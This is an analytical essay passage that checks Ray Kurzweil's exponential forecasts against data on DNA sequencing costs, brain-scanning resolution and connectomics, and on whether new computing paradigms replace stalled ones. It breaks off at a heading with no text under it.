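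Applied Biosystems began selling the first automated DNA sequencer in 1987. The machines that arrived in 1999 used thin capillary tubes instead of slabs of gel and could run around the clock. Each tube handled only one stretch of 500 to 600 bases at a time, so producing much more sequence required many more tubes and machines.

Massively parallel sequencing removed this constraint. A machine fixes millions of DNA fragments to a surface and reads them all at once as an enzyme copies them. In Illumina's version, each added base carries a fluorescent dye and a chemical block, so every strand grows by exactly one base per cycle. The machine photographs the surface to identify the new base on each strand, removes the dyes and blocks, and repeats the cycle. Because the fragments share the same chemicals and machine time, packing more of them onto the surface makes each base cheaper to read.

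454 Life Sciences introduced the first of these machines in 2005, and Solexa, which Illumina later bought, followed in 2006. The 454 machine detected a by-product that the enzyme releases each time it adds a base. Scientists used the machine to sequence the genome of James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, in two months for less than $1 million (*Gene editing in the context of an increasingly complex genome*).

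However, the readings are short, typically 75 to 150 bases on Illumina's machines. Assembling a genome from such small pieces is hard, so laboratories usually align them to the reference sequence that the Human Genome Project produced at much greater cost. Wetterstrand and LoTempio therefore remark that the "$1000 genome" is really a $1,000 alignment.

Newer methods read much longer stretches. Oxford Nanopore's machines pass a strand of DNA through a tiny pore and infer the bases from changes in an electric current. A single reading can cover 150,000 bases, long enough to place it in the genome even if it contains more errors. Pacific Biosciences' machines monitor individual enzymes at work and produce readings that are both long and accurate. Long readings have generally cost more per genome, but they let scientists assemble a new genome without relying as heavily on the reference, an improvement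 that a chart of cost per base doesn't show.

### Three periods in one trend

NHGRI began collecting costs from the centres it funds in 2001. Its cost per genome is an estimate for a genome of 3,000 megabases, where a megabase is a million bases:

cost per genome = cost per raw megabase × 3,000 × coverage

NHGRI assumes 6-fold coverage for Sanger sequencing, 10-fold for the one quarter in which it used data from 454 machines, and 30-fold for the short reads used since April 2008. The table gives the halving time for each period, calculated from that period's first and last estimates.

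| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost per genome at the end | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 19.5 |
| January 2008 – October 2011 | $3.1 million | $7,743 | 5.2 |
| January 2012 – May 2022 | $7,666 | $562 | 33 |
| Whole series | $95.3 million | $562 | 14 |

The average halving time was fourteen months, but none of the three periods had a halving time close to that. Sequencing costs fell fastest between October 2007 and October 2009, when they dropped by a factor of 100.

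The cost per raw base fits Kurzweil's claim even better than the cost per genome, with an average halving time of 12.6 months over the whole series. The two measures differ because the sequencing method changed. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a raw megabase fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. But each genome now needed five times as much raw sequence, so the cost per genome fell only by a factor of about five. The cost per genome is the better guide to what scientists gained, because a raw base in a short read is less useful than one in a long read.

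The cost also fell unevenly after 2012. Much of the drop came in 2015, when the centres began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines designed to sequence human genomes in bulk. The estimate fell from $3,970 in January to $1,245 in October. It then took more than four years to halve again, reaching $606 in February 2020, and was only slightly lower in May 2022, at $562. Quarterly figures fluctuate, and the $4,046 listed for May 2016 is probably a mistake, since the cost per megabase for the same quarter implies about $1,200.

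These figures can also be used to test Kurzweil's confidence in 2006 that he could forecast the cost of sequencing a base in 2012. Halving NHGRI's estimate for January 2006 every year gives about $197,000 per genome in January 2012, about 26 times the actual estimate of $7,666. Halving the 2012 estimate every year gives about $7.50 for early 2022, about one-sixtieth of the actual estimate of $454.

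Rob Carlson, a physicist who studies the biotechnology industry, had drawn similar curves before the new machines existed. In *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies* (2003), he estimated how many bases one person could read or synthesise in a day, and compared the growth with Moore's law. Journalists later named the charts Carlson curves. Carlson has cautioned against treating them as a biological Moore's law, and the sudden change after 2007 supports his caution. He argues that Moore's law partly reflects the plans of chip makers, who have to commit billions of dollars to a factory years before it opens, and that biotechnology has no equivalent.

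### What the NHGRI figures leave out

The cost per genome covers the production of sequence data. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* lists labour, chemicals, overheads, raw data processing and machines, whose purchase price is spread over three years. The figure excludes the development of new technology and software, quality control, project management and computing equipment. It also excludes most of the analysis: assembling or aligning the sequence, finding where it differs from the reference, and working out what the differences mean. If these excluded costs fall more slowly than the cost of sequencing, they make up a growing share of the total cost of a useful genome.

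For many years, the NHGRI estimates were not for actual human genomes. The centres were mostly sequencing other species and samples, and human projects became the majority of their work only in 2009. The dog genome, which is similar in size to ours, had cost about $30 million by its publication in 2005. The NHGRI estimate for October of that year was $13.8 million, but the dog project had also paid the higher prices of earlier years.

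The costs in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would shorten the halving time for 2012–2022 from about 33 months to 30, which is closer to Kurzweil's figure but still two and a half times as long.

### Prices since 2022

NHGRI's published estimates stop at May 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace them, because laboratories now combine different methods for different purposes. More recent figures come mainly from companies that sell the machines:

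- Illumina announced a $200 genome in 2022, with its NovaSeq X machines.
- Ultima Genomics, an American competitor, announced a $100 genome in 2022 and an $80 genome in 2025.
- MGI, a Chinese manufacturer whose American affiliate was Complete Genomics, announced a genome for less than $100 in 2023.
- Roche presented a new method in 2025 that converts DNA into a longer molecule, with the letters further apart, before passing it through a pore. It planned to start selling the machines in 2026.

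These are advertised prices, not measured costs. Advertised prices usually cover the chemicals for a machine running at full capacity, whereas NHGRI also counts labour, equipment and overheads. Comparing Ultima's $80 with NHGRI's $562 would therefore exaggerate the recent fall in cost.

Comparing one announced price with another is fairer. Illumina advertised a $1,000 genome in January 2014, when it introduced the HiSeq X Ten, and Ultima announced its $80 genome eleven years later. Between these announcements, the price halved about every three years, close to the rate in NHGRI's data for 2012–2022. The true decline may have been slower, since Illumina's $1,000 included part of the cost of the machines.

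### Cheaper genomes and medical benefits

Kurzweil expects medicine to improve at a similar pace. In his 2005 book, he describes drugs as essentially an information technology whose price-performance doubles every year. His example is AIDS drugs, which at first worked poorly and cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year. By 2005 they worked reasonably well and cost close to a hundred dollars in poor countries. But much of that fall in price came from generic copies of existing drugs, so it is weak evidence of how quickly genetic knowledge leads to new ones.

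One of Kurzweil's forecasts provides a more direct test. In the 2006 talk, he described an experiment in which scientists turned off a gene in the fat cells of mice. The mice ate ravenously, stayed slim and lived 20 per cent longer. Watson had predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked and stay slim, and Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten. No such drug was on sale by 2016, and the weight-loss drugs that have since become popular work largely by reducing appetite.

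In 2003 Collins and other leaders of the Human Genome Project also hoped that genome science would soon begin to reveal the hereditary factors in heart disease, cancer, diabetes and schizophrenia. By the summer of 2010, NHGRI's cost per genome had fallen about three-thousandfold since 2001. Yet the journalist Nicholas Wade wrote that year that medicine had not seen much of the promised benefit, and that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in the search for the causes of common disease. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quoted him in a criticism of Kurzweil.

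Much of the difficulty is in interpreting the genome. Watson's differed from the reference at 3.3 million single letters, and a doctor has to find the few that might affect a patient's health. Medical sequencing can also require more data than research does. To find the mutations in a cancer, a laboratory compares the tumour with the patient's healthy tissue, and the coverage can exceed 90-fold, three times what NHGRI assumes.

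The benefits have grown since 2010, most clearly for rare diseases caused by a change in a single gene. In a pilot study for England's 100,000 Genomes Project, published in 2021, sequencing the genomes of patients with a suspected rare disease led to a diagnosis for about a quarter of them.

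## The resolution of brain imaging

Brain scanning is the weakest of Kurzweil's three cases. If the resolution of non-invasive scanners had doubled every year since 2005, the best scans of brain activity in 2026 would show details about 8 micrometres across, roughly the size of a red blood cell. The best published scans show details about 350 micrometres across. By volume, that is a shortfall of about 90,000-fold, compared with a few hundredfold for computing. Methods that open the skull or cut up dead tissue have advanced much further. But the cutting methods could already resolve individual connections in the 1980s, and their progress since then has been in how much tissue they can process.

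### The evidence behind the claim

Spatial resolution is the size of the smallest detail a scanner can distinguish. Halving the edge of a voxel counts as one doubling of resolution by length but three by volume. Temporal resolution is the shortest interval between two events that the scanner can tell apart. Invasive methods open the skull or put something inside it, and destructive methods slice up a dead brain.

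The twelve-month doubling time that Kurzweil gave in his 2005 book had already appeared in a September 2000 article in the magazine Business 2.0, along with a 26-month doubling time for scanning speed. When a member of an internet mailing list quoted the article, another member, mez (2001), wrote to Kurzweil to ask for the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence* reports a third rate from Kurzweil, a doubling every 18 months for image reconstruction. That trend mostly reflects faster computers, so it is weak evidence of progress in scanners.

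The endnote to the 2005 claim gives no figures, only the same three sources that *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning* credits for the chart: a 1990 book about the economics of CT scanners, the head of the company Neuromed, and a 2000 paper about an experimental 8-tesla MRI machine. The sources cover both CT, which uses X-rays, and MRI, which uses magnets and radio waves. Kurzweil could reasonably reply that a long-run trend should include such a change of method. Mixing commercial products with a one-off research machine is harder to defend, because the last point on the line then depends on which experiment the author picks.

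A rough check suggests that the claimed rate was too high even for the period before 2000. The first CT scanners, in the early 1970s, had pixels about 3 mm wide. The title of the 8-tesla paper gives the image size as 2K by 2K pixels, which makes each pixel about 0.1 mm wide if the image covers a head-sized field of 20 cm. This is a thirtyfold improvement in 28 years, so pixel width halved about every six years, whereas yearly doubling of resolution by volume would require it to halve every three years.

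The same 0.1 mm fits poorly with the trend after 2000, because it is finer than the pixels in most of the best images made since. However, pixel size is only a nominal resolution. A scanner's operators can make the pixels as small as they like, but smaller pixels add no detail if noise swamps the signal in each one.

### The projection for 2026

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet, measured in teslas (T), to align some of the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water. A radio pulse knocks them out of line, and they give off a faint radio signal as they recover. Additional magnetic fields that vary across the head make the signal's frequency depend on where it comes from, so a computer can work out how much of the signal came from each voxel. Functional MRI (fMRI) repeats this every second or so to track blood oxygen, which rises and falls with brain activity.

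Kurzweil gave the resolution of fMRI in 2005 as one to three millimetres. The table extends both ends of that range at his claimed rate.

| Year | Starting from 1 mm | Starting from 3 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1 mm | 3 mm |
| 2014 | 125 µm | 375 µm |
| 2020 | 31 µm | 94 µm |
| 2026 | 8 µm | 23 µm |

The 2014 row matters because Kurzweil (2006) chose that year for brain scanning when he said his forecasts were likely to be correct. Functional scans reached the coarse end of the 2014 range only in the 2020s. *Next-generation MRI scanner designed for ultra-high-resolution human brain imaging at 7 Tesla* describes a machine that routinely performs fMRI at 0.35 to 0.45 mm. Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, also reached 0.35 mm, using a 10.5-tesla scanner at the University of Minnesota. They could see activity in the middle layer of the visual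 cortex, where signals from the eyes arrive. This activity was not clearly visible at the more usual 0.8 mm.

This is real progress, but much slower. Going from 1 mm to 0.35 mm makes the volume of each voxel 23 times smaller, which is four and a half doublings in 21 years, or one about every 4.6 years. Starting from 3 mm shortens the doubling time to 2.3 years, but that compares an ordinary scan of 2005 with the best of 2026. Kurzweil mentioned experiments in 2005 that could already map structures a fraction of a millimetre wide, and starting from those would lengthen the doubling time.

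Anatomical scans, which show structure rather than activity, can use smaller voxels because they don't have to be fast. The table lists some of the finest images of living human brains. The first two rows come from *Highest Resolution In Vivo Human Brain MRI Using Prospective Motion Correction* (Stucht, Danishad and colleagues, 2015), and the third comes from *Motion-Correction Enabled Ultra-High Resolution In-Vivo 7T-MRI of the Brain* (Federau and Gallichan, 2016). The last two come from Iseult, an 11.7-tesla scanner near Paris. *In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) presents the scanner's first images of living people, and *Design of an 8‐Channel Transmit 32‐Channel Receive 11.7T Head Coil* (2026) reports finer ones.

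| Year | Field | Voxel (mm) | Voxel volume (mm³) | Scan time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 T | 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.6 | 0.009 | 51 min |
| 2015 | 7 T | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.008 | 57 min |
| 2016 | 7 T | 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 | 0.043 | 124 min |
| 2024 | 11.7 T | 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 | 0.036 | 5 min |
| 2026 | 11.7 T | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.008 | 25 min |

The smallest voxel in the table had the same volume in 2026 as in 2015, whereas yearly doubling would have made it about 2,000 times smaller. Speed and coverage did improve. The 2015 scan at 0.2 mm took nearly an hour and covered a slab of brain 2.8 cm thick, while the 2026 scan covered the whole brain in less than half the time.

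Ordinary practice has changed even less. *Multiscale characterization of the human claustrum from histology to MRI* (2026) reports that a whole-brain scan of 15 minutes or less can now achieve a resolution of 0.5 mm at best, but that 1 mm is still the most typical in the literature.

### Why finer MRI takes so much longer

The signal from a voxel comes from the water inside it, so it is proportional to the voxel's volume, as Stucht and colleagues explain. Halving the length of a voxel's edges reduces the signal to an eighth but leaves the noise about the same.

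The simplest remedy is to repeat the scan and average the results. The signal then adds up in proportion to the number of scans, but the noise is random and partly cancels, so it grows only with the square root. *Magnetic resonance microscopy of samples with translational symmetry* states the resulting rule: M² scans improve the ratio of signal to noise M-fold. Recovering an eightfold loss therefore takes 8², or 64, times as many scans:

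signal-to-noise ratio ∝ voxel volume × √(scan time)

If a scanner makes a good image at 1 mm in ten minutes, an equally good image at 0.5 mm takes nearly 11 hours with the same magnet and antennas, and one at 0.25 mm takes four weeks. Reaching the 8 micrometres projected for 2026 would require seven halvings from 1 mm and a scan of about 84 million years.

Real scanners avoid part of this penalty because they use stronger magnets and more sensitive antennas, and because their operators accept noisier images and clean them up with software. The next-generation 7-tesla machine, for example, uses up to 96 small antennas around the head. But to keep to Kurzweil's trend at a fixed scan time, such improvements would have to double the scanner's sensitivity every year.

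The Iseult MRI scanner shows how much effort one large increase in sensitivity takes. France's atomic energy commission launched the project in 2001. According to *Commissioning of the Iseult CEA 11.7 T whole-body MRI*, the design took five years of research and the magnet took seven years to build, reaching full strength in July 2019. The magnet weighs 132 tonnes and contains 182 km of superconducting wire, kept within two degrees of absolute zero by 7,000 litres of liquid helium. Scans of living people began in 2023.

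Boulant and colleagues compared images made at three field strengths, each in 4 minutes 17 seconds with slices 1 mm thick. The pixels were 0.5 mm wide at 3 tesla, 0.325 mm at 7 tesla and 0.2 mm at 11.7 tesla. The voxels at 11.7 tesla were thus 6.25 times smaller in volume than at 3 tesla and 2.6 times smaller than at 7 tesla. On a trend that doubles yearly, those gains would take 2.6 years and 1.4 years, but the project took more than twenty years.

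*Germany’s journey toward 14 Tesla human magnetic resonance* describes plans for a 14-tesla scanner, but stronger magnets can't close the gap between actual and claimed progress. If sensitivity keeps rising with field strength as it did in the Iseult comparison, going from 11.7 to 14 tesla will shrink voxels by about a fifth, equal to four months of progress at the claimed rate.

New scanners also spread slowly. *High-Field fMRI for Human Applications* (Olman and Yacoub, 2011) counted dozens of 7-tesla scanners bought or installed over the previous decade, and by 2023 there were just over a hundred. Physics World lists high cost among the obstacles to using the next-generation machine in hospitals, and finer brain scans have no mass market to bring the price down.

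### Moving heads, radio heating and blood

Head movement would limit the resolution of brain scans even if scanners had unlimited sensitivity. Breathing and heartbeat shift the head by fractions of a millimetre, swallowing jerks it, and relaxing neck muscles let it drift by several millimetres during a long scan. Stucht and colleagues call this a "biological resolution limit". To get past it, they made each volunteer a dental brace with a small patterned marker on the end. A camera inside the scanner tracked the marker 60 times a second, and the scanner adjusted its aim to follow the head.

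Motion is still a problem ten years later. It spoiled about two-thirds of the high-resolution scans in the first Iseult study. Obriot, Amor and colleagues (2026), in *Human fMRI at 11.7T*, corrected for it by very briefly measuring head position before each part of the scan. Average displacement fell from 0.55 mm in uncorrected runs to 0.05 mm in corrected ones. That reduction is impressive, but the remaining displacement is still six times the width of the voxels that Kurzweil's trend projects. These methods also treat the head as a rigid object, but the brain changes shape slightly with every heartbeat.

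Stronger fields also bring a safety limit, because the radio pulses heat the tissue more as field strength increases. At 11.7 tesla the radio waves are also short enough to interfere with one another inside the head, so the pulse is too strong in some parts of the brain and too weak in others. Iseult's engineers counter this by driving several transmitters at once with pulses calculated to even out the radio field. In the 2026 images, peak local heating ranged from 3.7 watts per kilogram of tissue for the 0.2 mm scan to 11.7 for another type of scan at 0.6 mm. International safety rules normally allow 10 in the head, and 20 under medical supervision.

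The magnetic field itself seems harmless at this strength, at least in the short term. The Iseult team scanned 20 volunteers for 90 minutes each. Another 20 went through the same session with the magnet secretly off and recorded scanner noise playing. Tests of balance and attention showed no significant differences between the groups. Blood samples from the scanned volunteers showed no significant increase in chromosome damage.

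fMRI has a more basic limit, which Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005. It measures blood oxygen, which is only an indirect sign of neural activity. A neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second, but the blood responds over several seconds and supplies a whole neighbourhood of cells. Voxels of 8 micrometres would therefore give a very sharp picture of blood vessels, and many of the voxels would contain no vessel at all. The slow blood response also limits the benefit of faster scanning. Kurzweil reported a temporal resolution of about one second for the newest fMRI of 2005, and the 2026 experiments at 11.7 tesla took 2.1 seconds per image of the whole brain. Other scanners are quicker, but at coarser resolution.

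MRI can resolve finer detail in a dead brain, which doesn't move and can be scanned for longer, but it still falls short of the trend. Edlow, Mareyam and colleagues (2019), in *7 Tesla MRI of the ex vivo human brain*, imaged a whole brain after death at 100 micrometres. In rat brains, *Ultra-high resolution magnetic resonance microscopy of in situ gadolinium gold nanoparticle-labeled cells* (2025) reported clear contrast between tissues at 50 micrometres, but none at 20 until software removed some of the noise. Twenty micrometres is within the range that the trend projects for living people in 2026.

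### Wiring diagrams from dead tissue

Kurzweil's forecast for the 2020s relied on more than MRI. By his account, a resolution of just under 200 nanometres approaches what full reverse engineering of the brain requires. Resolution that started at 1 mm in 2005 and doubled yearly by volume would not reach that level until 2042, well after his date of 2029 for human-level AI. He therefore needed other ways to see the brain's wiring, and he described destructive scanning and nanobots.

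Destructive scanning was already far sharper than MRI. Kurzweil cited a machine at Texas A&M University that could slice and scan an entire mouse brain at 250 nanometres in a month. Electron microscopes, which use electrons instead of light, resolve a few nanometres, enough to see the synapses where neurons connect. Biologists had used them to produce the first connectome, a map of all 302 neurons of a tiny worm, published in 1986. Since then, the obstacle has been cutting, imaging and tracing enough tissue, rather than resolution.

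The largest complete brain map so far is of the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through thousands of slices, but it often merged two cells or split one, and people spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its errors. In 2025 another group, led from the Janelia research campus in Virginia, completed a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons in all.

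The largest complete wiring diagram of a nervous system grew from 302 neurons to 139,000 in 38 years, which is nearly nine doublings, or one every 4.3 years. At that rate, a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would be mapped in the early 2060s and a human brain early in the next century. But two data points are a weak basis for a trend. The record as late as 2023 was a fly larva with 3,000 neurons, so progress has come in jumps, and a forecast made that year would have put both dates much later.

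In mammals, researchers have so far mapped only small pieces of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project, a collaboration of American laboratories, published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Before cutting the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so the map links wiring to behaviour. Imaging the tissue took five electron microscopes about six months.

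A mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large as that sample. The same five microscopes would need 250 years to image it, so a project would need many more. Proofreading is an even bigger problem. The fly took about half an hour of human work per neuron. At that rate, a mouse's neurons would take more than 16,000 years of working time, and they are much longer and more branched than a fly's. When the MICrONS map came out, people had fully corrected only a small percentage of its neurons.

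Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that a whole mouse connectome would cost between about $7.5 billion and $21.7 billion. The lower figure is nearly three times the nominal budget of the Human Genome Project. Most of the uncertainty comes from proofreading, the part that better AI is most likely to make cheaper.

Light microscopes may cut the cost of imaging. Ordinary light can't resolve details much smaller than 200 nanometres, but chemists can enlarge the tissue by soaking it in a gel that swells and stretches everything in it evenly. In 2025 researchers in Austria and at Google published a method called LICONN, which expands tissue about sixteenfold in each direction. This makes synapses visible under a standard light microscope, and dyes can show which proteins they contain, which electron microscopes don't. The demonstration covered about a thousandth of a cubic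 millimetre.

E11 Bio, an American non-profit laboratory, is trying to reduce the cost of proofreading. Its method, also announced in 2025, makes each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags. The tags act as a barcode, so software can recognise two separated pieces as parts of the same cell. E11 Bio hopes to reduce the price of a mouse connectome to around $100 million, about a hundredth of the usual estimate, but nobody has yet used the method on anything close to a whole brain.

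Kurzweil has a fair reply to much of this. He argued that reverse engineering doesn't require every connection, only enough of each region to learn its basic pattern. On that view a cubic millimetre of visual cortex is already a useful sample, and researchers could learn a lot from a few hundred well-chosen ones. But it would still take a large programme to collect them, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how it changes with learning. (Whether AI needs any of this is a separate matter.)

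### Recording many neurons at once

Understanding how a circuit works also requires watching its neurons fire. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons recorded simultaneously had doubled about every seven years. Nearly all of those experiments used electrodes inserted into the brain.

Cameras have since overtaken electrodes. Biologists can engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film thousands of them through a window in the skull. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) updated the data and found a doubling time of a little under two years for imaging, at most half the doubling time for electrodes. The post warns that new data could change these numbers a great deal. It attributes the speed to the phone and telecommunications industries,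 which have made good light sensors very cheap.

Brain imaging comes closest to Kurzweil's claim in the number of neurons it can record at once, and one comparison even favours him. In 2005 he described a camera system at the University of Pennsylvania that could follow about 100 cells. By 2021 a group at Rockefeller University had filmed about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, which is 13 doublings in 16 years. However, the gain came partly from giving up speed. The Pennsylvania system was designed to record every firing, to a thousandth of a second, while the Rockefeller microscope took only a few images per second and so missed most of the timing.

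Getting from a million neurons to the 86 billion or so in a human brain would take another 16 doublings, or about 33 years at the rate for imaging and 115 at Stevenson and Kording's. xcorr's answer to whether anyone will record every cell in the brain within 25 years is "Probably not with electrodes", which leaves more hope for light. But light scatters in brain tissue, and microscopes of this kind can image only about a millimetre deep. That is enough to get through a mouse's cortex, but most of a human brain lies centimetres below the surface. The method also needs a hole in the skull and genetically altered neurons.

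### Nanobots

Kurzweil expected that scanning the brain from inside would avoid all these obstacles. In his 2005 book, he predicted that nanobot technology would be viable by the 2020s. Billions of robots the size of a blood cell, seven or eight micrometres across, would travel through every capillary in the brain, examine the neurons up close and report over a wireless network. He called the forecast conservative and based it on projected trends in the size and cost of electronic and mechanical parts. He also noted that four major conferences were already devoted to such devices.

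The plan's one strong point is that almost every neuron lies within about 50 micrometres of a capillary, so a scanner in the bloodstream would be close to its target. The main difficulty Kurzweil discussed was the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. A robot small enough to slip through would be about 20 nanometres wide, too small to do much. He therefore suggested that the robot could stay in the capillary and either push a thin arm through the wall or scan through it with light, or that it could break through and repair the hole behind it.

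By December 2026 nobody had scanned a brain this way, in a person or an animal. The closest devices each do a small part of the job. In 2025 a group at Cornell University reported a wireless implant, about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, that transmitted brain signals from mice for a year. It is about forty times as long as Kurzweil's nanobot, and researchers have to insert it by hand. The same year, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into mice. The immune cells carried the devices through the blood-brain barrier to an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices could stimulate neurons when the researchers shone infrared light on the head. The devices don't record, move under their own control or communicate with one another.

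Power and communication may be harder to solve than size. A billion robots using ten nanowatts each would release ten watts of heat inside the brain, which itself uses about twenty. An antenna a few micrometres long would also send radio waves very inefficiently, because it is much shorter than any wavelength that passes easily through tissue. Kurzweil's book proposes the wireless network without calculating how much power it would need.

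## Does a new technology always take over when an old one stalls?

A new technology does not always take over. Computing has changed its basic technology at least four times without losing its exponential trend, and the cost of sequencing DNA fell faster after laboratories switched machines in 2008. But airliners fly no faster than they did around 1960, and the clock speeds of computer chips have risen very little since the mid-2000s. Kurzweil's second premise is that a successor arrives each time and keeps the trend going. The record supports the weaker claim that successors are common where buyers will pay for improvement, but nobody can tell from the old curve when they will come or how much they will add.

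### Why early growth hides the ceiling

Rabbits in a fenced field multiply exponentially while grass is plentiful, and stop when it runs short. The standard model of such growth is the logistic equation, in which growth depends both on the amount already there and on the room that remains:

growth per year = α × X × (1 − X/M)

Here X is the quantity, M is its ceiling and α is the growth rate at the start. The solution is an S-curve, where t₀ is the date at which X reaches half the ceiling:

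X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

While X is much smaller than M, growth is almost exponential. When X reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year at first with one that keeps doubling every year.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Current doubling time | Exponential is higher by |
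|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.01 years | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 years | 11% |
| 25% | 75% | 1.3 years | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 2 years | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 10 years | 900% |

On a logarithmic chart, an 11 per cent gap covers less than a twentieth of the space between two gridlines. The ordinary scatter of the points would hide a gap that small, so a trend can look straight when it has little more than three doublings left.

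The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book, based his critique on this mathematics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he judged that most readers could tell the two curves apart once growth had reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. His own examples show how poorly early data predict that ceiling. His S-curve for world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off at no more than about ten billion people, while his curve for population since the time of Christ has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. He put the error on the larger figure at up to 75 per cent, which is far too small to explain the difference.

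People have made long forecasts from such curves before. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on coal extraction, which had been doubling about every ten years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he later expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. World coal output has doubled only three or four times since 1904.

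### What a chain of S-curves requires

Kurzweil accepts that every technique has a ceiling. He discusses the example of rabbits in Australia, but argues that technology differs because its resources are "relatively unbounded". He says each generation of tools helps make the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep providing new options. The drawing in his 2005 book shows a series of S-curves, each rising faster and higher than the one before, which together form a continuing exponential.

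The pace of that exponential depends on how much each paradigm adds and how long the next one takes to arrive. Suppose each raises the ceiling a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. If successors come every 15 years, the doubling time is 1.5 years. If they come every 30 years, it is 3 years. With only a hundredfold gain each time, the doubling times are 2.3 and 4.5 years. The trend could therefore slow to a third of its former pace even if a successor appeared every time. Kurzweil's double exponential also requires the gains to keep growing or the intervals to keep shrinking.

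His five computing paradigms didn't follow such a regular pattern. The table shows roughly when each was the leading technology and how many doublings occurred on his fitted curve during that time.

| Paradigm | Years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical devices | 1900–1940 | 13 |
| Relays | 1940–1945 | 2 |
| Vacuum tubes | 1945–1960 | 7 |
| Separate transistors | 1960–1970 | 5 |
| Integrated circuits | 1970–2000 | 21 |

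Since 2000, integrated circuits have added about 17 more doublings, counting today's AI chips at 8-bit precision. They therefore account for more growth than the other four paradigms combined. All four paradigm changes happened between about 1940 and 1970, and for more than fifty years the trend has depended on improvements to one technology.

Only the end of the vacuum tube closely matches Kurzweil's description of a technique that reaches its limit while its replacement is still confined to a niche market. Engineers dropped relays because electronic switches were much faster, not because they had run out of ways to improve relays. Integrated circuits are made of transistors, so one could just as well count the two as a single paradigm from 1960 to the present. In DNA sequencing, too, laboratories abandoned the old method while it was still getting cheaper.

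Kurzweil also allows for successors that fail. In his account of how technologies age, the first challenger to a mature product is a "false pretender", which has advantages but lacks something essential. Cassettes were smaller than vinyl records and people could record on them, but they sounded worse and listeners couldn't jump to a track. The compact disc had neither fault, and it replaced the record. This account is a sensible description of many markets, but it makes the premise hard to refute, because anyone can call a failed successor a false pretender and keep waiting for a true successor.

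### The forecast of a sixth paradigm

Kurzweil made one forecast specific enough to check. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be just a few atoms wide. He thought it "obvious" that chips would then become three-dimensional. In a talk published by Edge a couple of years later, he expected three-dimensional chips in ten or fifteen years, in plenty of time to take over from flat ones.

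By 2005 Kurzweil was calling the sixth paradigm three-dimensional *molecular* computing. He thought the most likely material was the carbon nanotube, a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms that can be as little as a nanometre across. He cited a theoretical switching speed of a thousand gigahertz and a wafer from the company Nantero with ten billion nanotube junctions. He thought chemists would probably make such circuits in small flasks, without the multibillion-dollar factories that silicon needs. He acknowledged that some nanotubes conduct like plain wire and can't act as switches, and that nanotubes tend to grow in every direction, but he reported progress on both problems.

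Nanotubes did not replace silicon. In 2019, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a working nanotube processor with about 14,000 transistors, when the processor in a good phone had several billion. Lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, was also still improving. That year, the first phones went on sale with chips printed using extreme ultraviolet light, whose much shorter wavelength allows finer patterns.

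Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, did stall. Kurzweil's book reports that transistors had become about a thousand times faster in thirty years, a doubling every three years. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. At the earlier rate, its successors would have reached nearly 500 gigahertz by 2025, but the fastest desktop processors run at about 6, and AI chips typically at around 2.

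Heat limits a chip's clock speed, because power use rises in proportion to the speed and to the square of the voltage. For decades engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so they could raise the speed without overheating the chip. By about 2005 they couldn't lower the voltage much further, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off.

Kurzweil's explanation for yearly doubling depended on transistors getting faster as well as more numerous. Once their speed stopped rising, twice as many transistors could do only twice the work, which fits the two-year doubling seen in graphics processors.

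Engineers found other ways to use the extra transistors. They put several processors on one chip, a change Kurzweil noted in 2005 and correctly expected to continue. They also designed chips for particular tasks, such as the multiplications in a neural network, and used fewer bits for each number.

Chipmakers also built upwards, most successfully in memory. The flash memory in phones and laptops now has hundreds of layers, and stacks of memory beside AI chips supply them with data quickly. A manufacturer can etch through many layers of flash in one step, so stacking makes each bit cheaper. Processors are harder to stack because each layer of logic needs its own expensive printing steps, and the inner layers can't easily get rid of their heat. Most arithmetic therefore still takes place on flat silicon.

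### Did the sixth paradigm arrive?

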